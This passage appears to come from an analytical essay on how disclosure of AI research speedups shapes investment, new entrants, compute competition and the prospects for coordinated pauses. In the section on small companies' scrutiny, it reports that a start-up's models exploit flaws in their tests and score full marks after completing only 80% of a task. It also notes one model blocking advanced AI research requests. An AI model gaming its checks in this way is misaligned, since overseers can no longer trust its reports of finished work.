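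Disclosure could still have led investors to accept higher valuations. Mirendil's valuation went from $1 billion in June to a reported $5 billion in November. OpenAI's detailed account of its research automation, published in September, came early enough to have contributed. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast came out in early November, too late to explain the increase, since Huxiu had reported talks at $5 billion by mid-October.

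Investment totals show no sign of a surge after the disclosures, though they are only a rough test. About $3 billion of the $5 billion arrived in the six months to mid-October, the period when Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures, and about $2 billion arrived in the three and a half months before that. Investors therefore committed roughly $500 million a month in the later period and slightly more in the earlier one. Both totals are incomplete, and a single billion-dollar round would change the comparison.

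However, the same article names evidence from inside the leading developers as one reason for the investment. It describes investors who worry that larger training runs are bringing smaller gains, and who have seen early signs that AI is starting to run experiments and speed up the next round of research at these developers. They want to buy in before the method has proved itself, while shares are still cheap. People who worry about disclosure expect it to have this effect.

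Investors also worried that the leaders would win. When Chen first approached them in February 2026, the sceptics asked how he would make money and how he would compete if OpenAI and Anthropic did the same thing. He still raised money seven months later, though Chaoyan's total is about a twentieth of Mirendil's.

Newcomers need much less money than the $10 billion in the earlier example. If joining costs $1 billion and winning is worth $100 billion, a 1% chance of winning is enough to break even on average. An early investor may not need the company to win. Anyone who bought into Mirendil at a $1 billion valuation made a large paper profit within five months, as long as later investors were more optimistic.

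In Mirendil's case, what the leading developers withheld mattered as much as what they disclosed. Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), in *Investing in Mirendil*, argued that most major AI companies have built research platforms for themselves but have little reason to let competitors use them. They noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked requests for advanced AI research. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was therefore funding an independent company to build a platform of the kind the leaders would not sell. If the leaders had sold their platforms, Mirendil would have had less reason to exist, but many more organisations could have automated AI research.

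### Stock and bond prices after model releases

Economists have used event studies, which compare prices just before and just after an event, to measure how investors react to AI advances. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated each American company's exposure, meaning how much of its work generative AI could do. They compared the share prices of the most and least exposed companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day.

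In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured the yields on American government and corporate bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Investors who suddenly expected much faster economic growth would normally demand higher yields, so the releases do not seem to have convinced bond investors that such growth was coming. Whatever the reason, lower yields make it cheaper to borrow for data centres.

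Neither study shows whether advances draw in new developers. A company's shares can rise because investors expect it to use AI rather than build it, and Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek's R1 showed that an advance can also make investors expect less spending on chips. It would be hard to use share prices to measure the response to METR's estimate for Anthropic, because METR published it in the weeks between Anthropic's prospectus and its first day of trading, so any movement in prices could be a reaction to the share sale.

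### Why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX changed course

Large technology companies could matter much more than start-ups because they already own chips. Meta changed course most sharply. In January 2025 The Information reported that Meta had set up "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's R1. That April, Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers. In June the company invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and brought its AI work together in Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves".

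Meta also moved chips to frontier AI. Outside estimates in mid-2025 put about half of its AI compute in the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, but by the end of the year the company had "pivoted hard", according to Epoch AI. It also signed large contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meta was reacting to better models from other companies and to what it saw in its own models. It was not reacting to published figures on how much AI sped up a leading developer's research, because the detailed figures came out in 2026.

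Microsoft's reason was that its agreement with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. The following month, the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to work on superintelligence. In December, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put AI models, chips and quantum computing under one executive, citing the progress of Amazon's own models and chips.

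SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, has moved partly in the other direction. According to Epoch AI, it has "overhauled its business model" to rent some of its compute to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. It still plans a large expansion of Colossus 2, its second data centre in Memphis, so it hasn't given up on frontier models. But a developer that is behind can sometimes do better business by renting chips to the leaders than by trying to catch them.

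Several Chinese companies turned publicly towards self-improving AI between July and September 2026. Tencent released a research agent that it said could improve itself. ByteDance published three papers on the subject, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called self-improvement the technical path to superintelligence. The figures in Anthropic's June essay may have encouraged these moves, but Tencent and ByteDance had probably started before June, because writing three papers or training an agent takes months.

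### How far behind the followers are

One measure of the gap is how long ago the best closed models reached the level of the best open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

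Raschka compared publicly available models. If a leading developer has had a better model internally for three months, Moonshot is closer to six months behind what that developer's researchers are using, unless Moonshot also has an unreleased model. Benchmark scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is if a follower's model does well on tests but worse on long, messy research projects.

Even so, a three-month gap makes entry much easier. Anyone with enough chips can download Kimi and improve it. Chen told his interviewer that Chaoyan does no pretraining for now, because open models may already be good enough to build on. The company adds its self-improvement methods in the later stages of training. Such a newcomer starts a few months behind the leaders, not the two years assumed in the earlier example, so news of a leader's speedup is less likely to persuade it that the race is lost.

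Training a model from scratch has also become cheaper. Mirendil (2026) reported that one researcher working with agents pretrained a coding model in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of compute. Mirendil calls the model competitive, but it has an interest in saying so, and a competitive coding model is not necessarily close to the frontier. If AI agents keep reducing the staff and money needed, more companies will be able to enter whether or not the leaders disclose anything.

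### What newcomers take from the leaders

Newcomers need the chips and researchers that the leading developers also want. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has 100 units of AI compute and the leaders hold 45 of them. Newcomers arrive with money and outbid the leaders for 5 units. Total supply then grows to 120, and everyone keeps the same share of it as before:

| | World supply | Leaders | Newcomers | Everyone else |
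|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| After entry | 100 | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| After supply grows | 120 | 48 | 6 | 66 |

At first, entry leaves the leaders with 11% less compute. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as Kokotajlo's guess implies, their research slows by 5% to 6%. Once the supply of compute has grown, they have 48 units, more than they started with, and their research is about 3% faster than before anyone entered.

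But whether the newcomers sped up the leaders depends on how much supply would have grown without them. If supply would have reached 120 anyway, the leaders would have had 45% of it, or 54 units, so entry leaves them with 6 fewer units. If nobody would have built the extra 20 units without the newcomers' orders, the leaders gain 3. They break even if supply would have reached about 107 without the newcomers, because 45% of 107 is also about 48. So newcomers speed up the leaders in this example only if they are responsible for more than two-thirds of the growth in supply.

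The start-ups are far too small to do that, or to take anything close to 5 of every 100 chips. They have raised less than 1% of the nearly $700 billion that cloud companies expected to spend on AI in 2026. Recursive has committed $410 million to Amazon's cloud over several years. Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about four days.

Start-ups are more likely to suffer from the compute shortage than to cause it. Recursive's contract with AWS uses up about two-thirds of the money it has raised (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*), and the company said it would be the smallest such deal it ever signed. Chaoyan regards compute and good data as its biggest obstacles. The price of renting chips had risen 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. At the higher price, a start-up's money buys about 23% less compute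 than in January. Discovery Loop, which has over a billion dollars, has an easier time. Dean writes that it runs experiments on a scale "on par with much larger organizations".

A company of Meta's size could plausibly take 5 units. Meta's frontier AI division used 6% to 8% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on how quickly buyers install new chips. But Meta had previously used many of those chips to recommend posts and advertisements, so moving them to frontier AI increased the total compute devoted to frontier models without taking any from OpenAI or Google. Meta competed with the leaders for chips only when it began renting from cloud companies.

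The newcomers affect the leaders more than their budgets suggest because they draw away experienced researchers. Dean's co-founders include Oriol Vinyals, a central researcher on Gemini, and Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior Google engineer. Mirendil's founders came from Anthropic, and Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3, started a company called Core Automation. Such people are hard to replace, so their departure may slow the leaders slightly, at least until others take over their work.

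The people who leave may also get more done elsewhere. Dean estimates that Discovery Loop's staff are at least ten times as productive as those he has seen at other organisations, though he is a founder judging his own company after about three months, and he didn't explain which measures he used. Still, researchers who no longer have to share chips with a billion users, or wait for a large company to approve their plans, could find things they would not have found at Google.

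### When newcomers speed up the leaders

Over several years, higher demand for compute leads companies to build more chip factories, data centres and power plants. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. If supply triples in a year, it grows from 100 to 120 units in two months. Leaders who lost 5 of their 45 units to newcomers would be back at 45 in less than six weeks, even if their share of the supply did not increase.

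The leaders and the cloud companies that supply them account for most of the demand behind this growth. Only a newcomer with hundreds of billions of dollars, such as a large government or another technology giant, could change the trend much, and even such a newcomer may soon be unable to. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

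A newcomer can help the leaders directly by building a data centre that one of them later uses. xAI entered the race in 2023 and later rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. xAI said it had built the first part in 122 days. If xAI had never existed, Nvidia would presumably have sold the data centre's chips to someone else, perhaps to one of Anthropic's suppliers. But finished buildings with enough electricity were also scarce, and Anthropic got one sooner than it could have built its own.

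Newcomers also pay the leaders' suppliers and sometimes the leaders' parent companies. Recursive's $410 million goes to Amazon, which supplies Anthropic. Mirendil signed a contract worth over $100 million with Google's cloud business in August, according to 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026). Google has invested in Mirendil, and its parent, Alphabet, has invested in Discovery Loop, so they would profit if either company succeeded and might learn from them.

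The leading developers could gain more from a newcomer's discoveries than they lose from having fewer chips. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Recursive's automated system set new records on three benchmarks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If such improvements also work on large models, and Recursive publishes or sells them, a developer with a million chips will benefit more than a company with 25 employees. Mirendil plans to sell its agents to everyone, although the leading developers already have their own.

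Ricursive could affect the frontier most, because it wants to improve the supply of compute. Designing the most advanced chips takes 18 to 36 months, according to *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company. AlphaChip cut one step, the arrangement of components on a chip, from months to hours. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if Ricursive brought each new generation forward by a year, the leaders' money would buy about 30% more compute. Their research would then go about 13% faster, by Kokotajlo's guess. Manufacturing may prevent this, because a new design is of little use until factories can produce it in large numbers.

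### A closer race at the same top speed

New developers can make AI development more dangerous even if the most advanced developer moves no faster. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and reaches a capability that it doesn't know how to control. It can spend five months on safety and still be ahead. But if a newcomer is only two months behind, a leader determined to stay in front has less than two months for safety work.

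An agreement to slow down also gets harder to reach as the number of companies grows. If each company has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all of them agree 73% of the time when there are three companies, but only 43% when there are eight. In practice, companies influence each other, so each may agree because the others have, and a law could bind all of them at once. But a company that refuses can also give the others a reason to withdraw.

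Only companies near the frontier need to take part in a pause, so a start-up with a few thousand chips may not matter, but Moonshot probably does. If the leading developers stopped for six months while Moonshot continued at its present pace, it could match their best public models in about three months. It would take longer if Moonshot has been learning from those models, because the pause would soon leave it and similar followers with nothing new to learn from.

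Some newcomers have more to lose from a slowdown than the leaders do. Anthropic could stop automating AI research and still sell Claude, but Recursive's entire plan is to build AI that improves itself, so a ban on such research would leave it without a business. One investor told the Chinese magazine that research on AI that improves AI may now be the product itself, rather than just a cost of making one. Investors who backed such a company on that basis would have a strong reason to lobby against a pause.

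Small companies may also attract less scrutiny. California's SB 53 requires only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which exempts a start-up that has raised a billion dollars but sells almost nothing. Yet such companies face the same technical problems as the leaders. Chen said that Chaoyan's models often exploit flaws in the tests that check their work, and that some received full marks after doing only 80% of a task. He called this a big problem and said the company relies on experts from many fields to write better tests.

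### Sharing internal models with competitors

A 2026 essay proposes deliberately bringing followers closer to the leaders. Once a developer started using a new model internally, it would have to let researchers at competing developers use it too. The essay argues that developers automate their research, despite the risks, mainly because it gives them better research tools than their competitors have. If everyone had the same tools, each company would have less to gain from automating its research.

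In the essay's example, Anthropic leads in coding and Google DeepMind leads in scientific research. Today, Anthropic could use its superior coding model to build a better science model than DeepMind's. If it had to share the coding model, DeepMind could combine it with its own better scientific data and stay ahead in science. Anthropic would have paid for a model that helped its rival just as much. According to the essay, each company would therefore spend less on automating research and wait for someone else to do it, which would slow the frontier even without a limit on its speed.

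The essay admits, however, that sharing would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. This could be harmful, it adds, since a slowdown is much easier to arrange among fewer companies. The speedup would come before any drop in the leaders' investment, because followers can use a better model on the day they get access, while the leaders would cut their investment only gradually and might not cut it much. Better coding models also bring in a great deal of revenue, so companies would keep building them even if they gave no advantage in research.

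Disclosing the pace of AI research would not help laggards in the way that access to a leading model would. Meta has about a million chips and could use Anthropic's best internal model immediately if it had access, but it could not use a published speedup figure that way.

The shortage of compute would also make a sharing rule hard to enforce. The essay mentions that a developer might charge competitors absurdly high prices to keep them away. But a developer short of chips would have to run competitors' requests on chips it could use for its own experiments, so a high price might just reflect what those chips were worth to it. A regulator would have trouble telling which reason explained the price.
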